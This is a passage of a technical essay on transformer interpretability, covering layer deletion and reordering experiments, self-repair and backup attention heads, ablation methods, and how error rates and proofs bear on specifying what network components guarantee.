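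Counting paths does not fully explain the result. Deleting f1 also changes the inputs of f2 and f3, and the network can tolerate this only if their outputs change little or the changes don't matter. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) proposed instead that successive blocks refine an estimate of the same representation. It also noted that the swaps were only within one stage of the network, because the vectors had to match in size.

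### First, middle and last layers of language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the test to four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. Using a million tokens of text, they deleted each layer in turn, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, and compared the next-token predictions with those of the intact model. Their measures included the share of tokens for which the top prediction stayed the same and KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

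- **First layer:** deleting or swapping it was catastrophic. The model spread its probability over many tokens instead of favouring a few. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding.
- **Middle layers:** the models coped well with both changes, and swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer.
- **Last layer:** in Pythia, swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

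Apart from the catastrophic cases, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy. Lad and colleagues suggest four overlapping stages to explain the pattern. Early layers combine pieces of words, the next build up features of the text, later ones turn these into predictions, and the last sharpen the result. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

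### Six ways to run the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many layers at once. Their main models were Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They left the first and last few layers alone and varied how many layers in the middle they changed. For Llama 2, a score of 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the performance of the intact model, and they took the median over several benchmarks. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

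| Treatment of the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | quickly falls to guessing |
| Skip them | gradual decline |
| Run them all on the same input and average the results | better than skipping |
| Run them in reverse order | better than parallel |
| Run them in random order (average of ten shuffles) | better than reverse |
| Run them in parallel, three times over | least harm |

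Skipping the same percentage of layers had similar effects in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. The BERT tests normally include some further training, which lets the model adapt, while the Llama models stayed frozen.

Sun and colleagues do not discuss one possible explanation for the result with parallel layers. Averaging the results of ten parallel layers divides each layer's contribution by ten, and about ten repetitions would restore it if the contributions stayed the same. This is consistent with their finding that the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. So the improvement from repetition doesn't establish that the layers use one another's output.

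### Predicting a word and doing arithmetic

Results differed greatly between tasks, which the median doesn't show. Under most of the changes, performance fell fastest on arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and on abstract science questions. Parallel execution caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K, where performance collapsed.

In one example, a customer buys three each of shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. The intact Llama 2 model gets $49.50, $67.50 and $126, and a correct total of $243. With a few middle layers run in parallel, the model sets up the same multiplications but gets $50.50, $70.50 and $142, and then adds these to get $192.50 instead of $263.

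Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on the order of the layers because some step-by-step work happens within a single pass through the model. The length of the answer may also matter. If each token independently had a 95% chance of staying correct after the layers were reordered, a 50-token solution in which every token mattered would stay correct only about 8% of the time. A word-prediction test that scores one token at a time would show only the 95% rate for single tokens.

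### A shared format or small contributions

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers probably share a representation space. If so, every middle layer can use vectors from any other because the vectors all follow a common format. In contract notation, {F} layer {F} would hold for each middle layer, where F is some condition on the running vectors. F would be an invariant, and by Hoare's rule of composition, any sequence of middle layers would preserve it, including one that skips or repeats some of them.

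The repetition experiment is evidence against the strong form of this claim. If the centre layer preserves F, then running it repeatedly also preserves F. But when Sun and colleagues repeated it, the activations drifted away from those of the ordinary model, and performance collapsed. So either the centre layer doesn't preserve F, or F is so broad that the later layers fail on some vectors that satisfy it.

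Sun and colleagues also rely on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. They found high similarity between the running vectors at different middle layers. But similarity would also be high if each layer added only a small vector. For example, if a vector of length 10 passes through ten layers, and each adds a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the original and to the other additions, the result still has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original, even if no layer can use what another has added.

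The second reading is that each layer makes a small contribution and the rest of the network does not depend much on it. A numerical example shows why swapping can then do less harm than skipping. Suppose that one layer adds 1 and the next adds a tenth of what it receives:

| Order | Starting from 10 |
|---|---|
| as trained | 11, then 12.1 |
| swapped | 11, then 12 |
| first layer skipped | 11 |

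Skipping the first layer loses its whole contribution, while swapping the two layers loses only its effect of 0.1 on the second layer's contribution. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) gives this explanation for why networks tolerate swaps. Two layers can change places when neither has much effect on what the other adds, and they don't need a common format to do so.

The two explanations predict different results for layers that use one another's output. If a common format explains the tolerance, a layer that depends on an earlier one should still be able to use its output after other layers have moved, as long as the earlier one runs first. If small contributions explain it, tolerance should disappear where one layer depends heavily on another. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to measure how much a layer's contribution changes when an earlier layer is missing, and then test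 tolerance in the strongly connected pairs.

### How later models use their depth

For the first of these measurements, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers added. In the second half it had little effect on later layers, but it harmed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. So the later layers do important work, mostly without using one another's results, and the second reading explains why their order matters little.

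*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in the first two-thirds of many models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, so if the two are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution made the next layer adjust its correction. The effect appeared in five of seven model families and developed during training.

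The correction was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so the GPT-2 results of Lad and colleagues come from models without it. But Mistral has the correction and still tolerates reordering. Its layers do respond to one another, so its tolerance cannot come entirely from their independence. This is consistent with a partly shared format, but not with one in which everything a layer writes remains available to all later layers.

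Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, give more evidence that most layers make small contributions. In the Pythia models, the first and last layers turned the running vector by nearly a right angle, while the middle layers turned it by smaller, similar amounts. Deeper models took smaller steps. The directions of neighbouring steps were only weakly related, which does not fit gradual movement along a smooth path. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers act like an ensemble whose errors partly cancel.

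"Small" is relative here. For the 24-layer Pythia 410M, they compare the typical token with an idealised one whose vector turns by 0.45 radians (about 26 degrees) at every middle layer. To turn the vector that far, a perpendicular update must be almost half as long as the vector itself.

The evidence is mixed on whether harder problems need more layers in sequence. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models used later layers more for harder mathematics or for questions with more steps, which weakens Sun and colleagues' explanation of the arithmetic failures. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found much the same in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B, on tasks from common-sense questions to competition mathematics. But they estimated that about 60% to 75% of layers did substantial work in most models by one measure, and 75% to 95%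 by another, and they call their measures somewhat unstable. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, however, found that when a model recalled a fact, the first token of the answer needed more layers than the rest.

### Tolerance on average and preconditions

Whether two layers seem interchangeable also depends on the test. Garcia compared two: copying one layer's weights into the other's place, and exchanging the two layers. Each test produced a ranking, which he used to choose three layers to delete. He measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model assigns less probability to the correct next tokens:

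| Model | Increase when copying guided the choice | Increase when exchanging guided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 40.3% |

The effect of deleting a single layer varied widely. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, removing layer 17 raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing layer 6 raised it by 73.9%. The effects of deleting several layers also do not simply add up. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which sum to 17%, but deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%.

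These figures are averages over a sample of text, but a contract must hold for every input its precondition admits. In GPT-2 Medium, layers 4 and 5 were the most interchangeable pair. Across 100 prompts, the KL divergence after copying averaged 0.036 but reached 0.25 on the worst prompt. Garcia notes that true interchangeability would require a limit over all inputs, which nobody can compute by trying prompts.

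An average can also hide the failure of an entire task. Suppose a test contains a million tokens, 1,000 of which are answers to sums. If deleting a layer makes the model get every sum wrong and changes nothing else, 99.9% of its predictions stay the same, but a program that sends it only sums gets no right answers. Csordás and colleagues partly guarded against this by recording the largest effect over all tokens and prompts instead of the average, since some layers may be needed only rarely. But they used ten problems for most of these tests, and other inputs could produce a larger effect.

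Binary search also finds two of the three values in the unsorted array 7, 3, 5, but it is guaranteed to work only if the array is sorted, which a programmer can check first. The layer experiments show that some tasks, such as arithmetic, are risky, but they provide no condition that someone could check before deleting or moving a layer to guarantee the result.

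## Self-repair and components whose role depends on context

Deleting a layer shows how much worse a model's predictions are without it. This can differ from what the layer contributes in a normal run, because later layers may change their outputs when it is missing. For example, in 2022 researchers removed the three attention heads that seemed to carry out the last step of a task in GPT-2 small, and the model did the task almost as well as before.

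### Direct and total effect

A transformer's final vector is a sum of its components' outputs, so the logit of a token is also a sum, with one term for each component. (This assumes a fixed scale for the last normalisation step, which divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length.) A component's direct effect is its own term in that sum. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the change in the output when one alters the component and holds all the others at their values from the normal run. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change in the output when the other components can change in response.

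Self-repair is the gap between the two. In this invented example, someone ablates head A, and the table shows what each part adds to the logit of the right token:

| Part | Normal run | Head A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A later MLP | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Head A's direct effect on the logit is 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3. Head B supplies 0.2 by adding more to the logit, and the MLP supplies 0.1 by subtracting less. Self-repair can also exceed the direct effect, in which case the model does better without the head. It can be negative when later components do worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, treat the negative case as breakage rather than repair.

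A component can have a total effect of zero for very different reasons, as a toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows. Suppose a component outputs 5. In one network, a later component always outputs the negative of what it receives, so the two outputs sum to 0 with or without the first component. In another, the later component outputs 0 when the 5 is present and 5 when it is missing, so the sum is always 5. Ablating the first component changes neither sum, even though it never influences the answer in the first network and normally supplies the whole answer in the second.

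### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small handles a task that Sutter and colleagues later gave to untrained models. Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the model should fill in "Mary". The logit of the right name exceeded the logit of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. The researchers traced the task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

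To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, were now copying the name. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. In the normal run, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured the subject, John.

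Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness to missing parts. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. Often a single later attention layer then added more to the right answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, also lowered it less. When they ablated middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

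Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models, and also found self-repair. It was incomplete on average, but for the same head, later components restored far less than the lost contribution on some tokens and far more on others.

### Where the repair comes from

Part of the repair involves no response from any later head or MLP. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor in the normal run and S′ the divisor after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda show that

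change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the divisor from S to S′ so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit becomes (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale restores 0.19 logits, more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they call this a rough indication because the ratio is hard to measure on noisy data.

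Copy suppression is another source of self-repair. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined one head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model favour "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war". In the task with Mary and John, the same head lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers have raised it. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before this head, so the head lowers its logit less. This head and a similar one account for 39% of the self-repair by later heads in that task.

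According to McDougall and colleagues, backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit.

Some MLP neurons also cancel part of what earlier components wrote, and cancel less when there is less to cancel. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama 7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron of the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

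In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided the repair exactly into such parts, using the same kind of sentence about two names. When they ablated ten name-copying heads in the larger GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, changes in all other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14.

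### A switch or a counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components called "backup heads" behave the same way all the time, rather than switching on after a failure as the name suggests, and that an ablation only makes this behavior visible. Removing a part gives two measurements, one with the part and one without, which are not enough to distinguish a switch from a proportional response. Suppose a later component adds 0 in the normal run and 2 after the ablation. With the earlier signal at half strength, it would add 1 if its response is proportional, but might still add 0 if it is a switch.

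They tested this on four models from different families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between "true" and "false". The researchers varied the activation of these neurons along a scale called the dose, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Over this range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

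contribution = a + γ × λ.

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight: it opposes the earlier signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. With a = 2 and γ = −2, it adds 0 in the normal run and 2 at λ = 0, so it looks like a dormant backup. Of 81 later components (neurons and similar directions), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line on three values of λ and tested it on two others, where the median error was at most 9% of the range over which a component's contribution varied. When λ was outside the range from −1 to 1, the response flattened and the line no longer fit.

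Their scale also explains why ablation methods disagree. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. One unit of dose is one unit of activation, so setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −2. If the two values are 3 and 2, one unit of dose is half a unit of activation, and setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −5. The same intervention disturbs the second pair much more, relative to the difference between its values. The share of repair that comes from normalisation also depends on the method. Ahmad and colleagues, who exchanged values between matched statements, attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated for heads on ordinary text.

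A linear law with a stated range is closer to a contract than anything else in this work, because it describes what a component will do when its input changes. But the evidence covers one task and one position in the text, and the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". Of the ten GPT-2 small heads they tested on the task with Mary and John, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The law does not yet account for the uneven repair on ordinary text, which led Rushing and Nanda to doubt that a single mechanism exists.

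### One component in different contexts

A component can appear to change roles when its original description, based on a single task, was too narrow. The copy-suppressing head had earlier been called a "negative name mover" because it lowered the logit of the correct name in sentences about Mary and John. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. The broader description, "if the model is about to repeat a word from the text, lower that word's logit", fits both settings. It still does not specify by how much or exactly when, and a later component could depend on those details or on the unexplained 23.1%.

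The backup name movers are a similar case. Rushing and Nanda found that they move names on general text even without ablation, so the label "backup" fits only on the sentences researchers were studying when they chose it.

A component can also do the same thing in different contexts while other components use its output differently. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence such as "Barack Obama", are part of the circuit for Mary and John. There, their output indicates where the first "John" is rather than supplying the next word, and later heads use that position to steer the name movers away from it. Wang and colleagues found that replacing the position information from these and related heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the later heads directly. Replacing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. A contract for induction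 heads that guaranteed only a higher logit for the next word in a repeated sequence would omit the position information this circuit relies on.

Which components respond to one another also depends on the text. For each token, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that did most to repair one head in Pythia 160M. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens. The tendency of neighbouring layers to reverse each other varies as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues found a clear reversal in an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". The number rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

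A circuit found on one kind of prompt may not explain the model's behavior on others. The circuit for Mary and John relies on only one name being repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence in the middle that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The researchers do not fully understand what the circuit does with the altered sentences, but they observed that heads that normally attend to the second "John" also attend to the second "Mary".

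The choice of ablation also affects which circuit is found. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three different names. This average still contains the information that a name belongs in a certain place, so a head that supplies only that information would appear unnecessary. Setting the output to zero would remove this information too, but later parts of the model may rely on the average value, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results.

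### What removing one part cannot prove

In the example with heads A and B, removing B alone lowers the logit by 0.1, from 3.0 to 2.9, and removing A alone lowers it by 0.2. If the MLP responds only to A, removing both gives 0 + 0 − 0.3 + 2.8 = 2.5, a loss of 0.5 rather than the 0.3 obtained by adding the separate losses. The measurement for A was correct, but it depended on B being present and able to respond.

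A model that works without A and works without B may still fail without both. The frame rule would let us keep the claim about B after changing A only if B did not read what A writes. In a transformer, B is in a later layer and can read A's output from the residual stream, so the claim about B has to state what it assumes about A.

Testing components one at a time can also make unnecessary ones look necessary. Hadad and colleagues, who prove circuits robust to ranges of activations in the rest of a network, give an example with two inputs, p and q, that are each 0 or 1. Three components output q, p and p. The circuit combines them with "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of p cancel, so the result is always q. Removing any one component gives a wrong answer for some inputs, so all three look necessary. But the circuit still gives q when both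 copies of p are removed, so the component that outputs q is enough.

Wang and colleagues tried to deal with such cases by requiring a circuit to be complete, meaning that it should still perform like the whole model after the same heads are removed from both. If the model has two mechanisms that can each do the task and the circuit contains only one, removing that mechanism leaves the circuit with nothing while the model continues to work. A full test would need to try every set of heads, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. But a search that added heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible found sets where it reached 3.09 logits, almost as much as the model's original lead of 3.56 for the correct answer, so the circuit was not complete.

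### Specifying the group

Engineers deliberately build systems that compensate for failures, and they can still prove things about them. A website may run on three servers so that it stays available when one or two fail. Its specification requires only that some server answer correctly as long as at least one is working. The specification still holds when one server is turned off, and the other two are designed to take on its work. On this view, researchers who ablate one head and find it unnecessary have specified the wrong unit, and they should instead state what the name movers, the backup heads and the suppressing heads guarantee together.

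Self-repair does not make contracts impossible, because a contract can cover a group of heads. Contributions to the residual stream add up, so the group has a well-defined total, and the circuit's task suggests a guarantee that the right name gets a higher logit than the wrong one. Apart from a small constant in some models, the final normalisation multiplies the difference between two logits by a positive number, so it cannot reverse which is higher. A guarantee that the right name leads by at least 2 logits would be harder to meet, because the normalisation factor depends on the whole final vector, including contributions from outside the group.

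The comparison with servers is weaker when it comes to proving the guarantee. The website's designer has a list of the servers, which all run the same program, so one proof about the program covers all of them. The specification also states how many may fail. Researchers have to discover the members of a group of heads by experiment. The eight backup name movers behave differently from one another, so a proof about one would not cover the rest. Nobody designed the group to tolerate a stated number of failures, and Wang and colleagues found by searching that some combinations matter much more than others.

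The size of the group can also change from model to model. Gupta and colleagues damaged the name-copying heads in six Pythia models by similar amounts, then asked which other heads they needed to include to cover 90% of the positive response. One head was enough in the model with 1 billion parameters, and 34 were necessary in the one with 12 billion. They chose the heads on one set of sentences and measured their effect on another. To see how much the response mattered, they also prevented it by holding the responding heads at their normal outputs. The table gives the results in logits for four of the models, where a negative loss means that the right name's lead grew:

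| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backup heads held fixed | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, the group more than made up for the damage, and a guarantee that the lead survives the loss of these heads would be plausible on average. In the 12B model, about two thirds of the damage reached the output. The backup heads still helped, since holding them fixed increased the loss by 0.30 logits, but the changes in the direct effects of all the responding heads added up to only 0.07. These numbers differ partly because the backup heads also influence later components, so one cannot work out what the group guarantees by adding up its members'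 direct effects.

A group specification is most likely to work for heads near the output, which mostly affect the logits directly. McDougall and colleagues found that the copy-suppressing head acts mostly in this way, with later components playing a smaller part. The specification would also need a precondition, such as exactly one of the two names being repeated, because GPT-2 small often fails when both are. Even when the precondition holds, the model sometimes assigns the wrong name a higher probability, so no choice of group would satisfy the guarantee on every sentence.

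The trend with size matters for compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model takes fewer resources to run. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of the name-copying heads to 4 bits each. In the 410M Pythia model, 55% of the loss in those heads' contribution reached the output, compared with 91% in the 12B model, though the rise between them was uneven. The share also rose overall with size in another model family, OPT. The experiments covered one task with sentences built from templates, and the Pythia models stop at 12 billion parameters. Even so, an engineer who compresses a small model and sees little harm cannot assume that the same treatment is safe for a larger one, because the small model's other heads may have been compensating for the damage.

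## Claims that are only approximately true, and how their errors add up

Even a well-chosen group of heads sometimes favours the wrong name, so a guarantee about the group has to allow for exceptions. Software proofs cover every input, even when a thousand of them are combined. For networks, researchers instead give each claim an error rate ε (epsilon), the share of inputs on which it may fail. These errors can add up across components, so a rate that looks small for one component can leave no guarantee for the whole network.

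### Adding up error rates

Suppose a network is a chain of components, and the claim about each one fails on 1% of inputs. The share of inputs on which every claim holds depends on how far the failures overlap:

| Components | Claims all fail on the same inputs | Failures are independent | Claims all fail on different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90.4% | 90% |
| 32 | 99% | 72.5% | 68% |
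| 100 | 99% | 36.6% | 0% |

A guarantee has to use the last column, because the error rates alone do not rule out those values. With 32 components, failures can cover 32% of inputs, leaving 68% without a failure, and with 100 components they can cover every input.

A 99% guarantee for the whole chain of 32 components allows each claim to fail on at most 0.03% of inputs. With 1,000 components, the limit is 0.001%. To be 95% confident that one claim meets the 0.001% limit, a tester needs about 300,000 inputs without a failure.

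### Four tests of an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues based their method on abstract interpretation, a kind of program analysis that runs a program on simplified descriptions of its data. They match a network to a human-readable program that has one step for each component. The abstraction map, α, translates activations into readable states, and the concretisation map, γ, translates readable states back into activations.

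They then state four axioms, each of which must hold on all but a share ε of inputs. Take a network with three components, and consider step 2 of the program:

| | Compare the readable states | Compare the network's final answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 2 alone** | Component equivalence: run component 1, translate its activation, and apply step 2. The result should match the translated output of component 2. | Component replaceability: do the same, then translate the result back and let component 3 finish. The answer should not change. |
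| **Steps 1 and 2 together** | Prefix equivalence: apply steps 1 and 2 to the input. The result should match the translated output of component 2. | Prefix replaceability: do the same, then translate the result back and let component 3 finish. The answer should not change. |

Each test of a single step starts from what the real network computed, so a mistake in step 1 never reaches step 2. In tests of a prefix, meaning all the steps up to some point, mistakes carry over from one step to the next.

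Component equivalence gives a weak form of prefix equivalence. If the program's state is correct after step 1, and the claim about step 2 holds for this input, then the state is also correct after step 2. Each step therefore adds at most ε to the error rate, so the error rate after i steps is at most i × ε. The last column of the table above lists this bound.

For the tests of final answers, Palumbo and colleagues could derive such a bound only by assuming that every component is invertible (its input can always be recovered from its output) and that the two translations undo each other. The first assumption fails for any component that reduces many numbers to a yes or a no. Redundancy can also hide errors. If two components carry the same information and the program describes both wrongly, replacing either one alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the information. Backup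 heads make up for the loss of a name mover in the same way. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a stricter axiom under which any set of components can be replaced at once, but they acknowledge that nobody can evaluate it efficiently in its current form.

### A transformer that checks logical formulas

They tried the axioms on their transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. It is right on 99.76% of test formulas. Their program has three steps:

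1. The first block reads the formula as a list of clauses.
2. In the second block, 34 of the 512 MLP neurons each respond to particular assignments of true and false. A neuron is "on" if its activation is above 0.5.
3. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on.

For step 2 they compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simple version, a neuron is on if the formula is true under any assignment on the neuron's list. The other version uses small decision trees, which can also express "true under this assignment but not under that one". These are the error rates, each the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

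| Test | Step 1 | Step 2, simple lists | Step 2, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable states, step alone | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Readable states, prefix | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answers, step alone | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Final answers, prefix | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The figure of 0.004% means that no mismatches occurred in about 80,000 test formulas when "x or y" and "y or x" count as the same clause. If the order has to match, the error rate is 84.9%.

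The decision trees describe the neurons more accurately, but the simple lists give the right final answer more often, so someone who tested only the final answers would choose the less accurate description.

Step 3 alone has an error rate of 0.43%. Adding the three rates for readable states, with decision trees, gives a worst case of 18.6% for the whole program, but the measured rate was 1.3%. The error shrinks because step 3 checks only whether any neuron is on, so a mistake about one neuron usually doesn't change the answer.

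The translation from step 2 back to activations, γ, artificially amplifies them. It sets every neuron that α counts as on to 2, although α's threshold is only 0.5. Without this amplification, the share of changed answers rose from 1.3% to 24.9% for the decision trees, and from 0.3% to 13.5% for the simple lists. Amplification is needed because the second block's attention lowers the score for "satisfiable" by up to almost 6, while each neuron raises it by at least 2.9 times its activation. A single neuron at 0.5 may add only about 1.5, but one at 2 adds at least 5.8, roughly enough to offset the attention. In the real network, several moderately active neurons often offset it together.

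So the network adds up the neurons' contributions, and the "any" in step 3 is a simplification that works only with the boost. The contract "on means above 0.5" between the neurons and the last component is too weak, like the first contract for `Sort`. An engineer could replace the neurons with something that meets this contract and still change about a quarter of the answers.

Palumbo and colleagues also deliberately damaged their program to see which tests would detect the damage. They replaced 1% of the clauses from step 1 with random ones, which corrupts almost 10% of formulas. The single-step tests of steps 2 and 3 gave the same results as before, but the error rate of the whole program rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

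The prefix tests are therefore necessary, but using them loses part of the benefit of proof by parts. If someone changes component 5 of a 32-component network, the prefix tests for components 5 to 32 have to be rerun, whereas in software a new procedure body only has to meet the old contract. Running the tests takes little compute, but the results apply only to this combination of parts and to inputs like the test data.

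The result can also depend on which states count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a published explanation of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They found no mismatches when they treated two states of the second component as equal if the difference did not affect any later result. When they compared the states rounded to one decimal place, the test failed on every input. The version that passed is close to the contract "whatever keeps the output the same", which is true by definition and hard to use.

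### Proofs of accuracy

Palumbo and colleagues estimate their error rates from samples. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

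Each proof has two parts. One is a procedure that computes a number from the model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument, valid for any weights, that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the arithmetic operations in the procedure:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
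| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same proof without the averaging step described below | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row uses the fact that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. Given 10, 50, 51 and 20, it puts about 77% of its attention on 51 and almost all the rest on 50. Because the head's output is a weighted average, the worst inputs are those in which only one wrong number draws attention away from the largest. If the model is right on every sequence made from 51, the final 20 and at most one of the other two numbers, such as 50, 50, 51, 20, then it is right on 10, 50, 51, 20. The number of cases is then on the order of 64^3 instead of 64^4. The proof also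 assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because the models hardly use position.

Checking every group of three numbers would make a proof too long, so the shorter proofs find the worst value of different quantities separately. This can be very pessimistic. Suppose that one part of the model contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is 0 or 10. The sum is always 0, but a proof that treats the parts separately adds the smallest value of the first, 0, to the smallest value of the second, −10, and can only conclude that the sum is at least −10. The separate activation ranges in the steering network had the same weakness. Gross and colleagues made the bounds less pessimistic by averaging out the part of a quantity that varies little and bounding only what remains, which raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

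All these proofs depend on a finite list of possible inputs. For continuous inputs such as images, provers have to propagate whole sets of inputs through the layers.

### Noise that nobody can summarise

The largest losses came from parts of the model that looked like noise. The table of attention scores for every pair of numbers is the product of four matrices, and it very nearly follows a simple pattern in which larger numbers score higher. The strength of this pattern, measured by its singular value, is about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest pattern.

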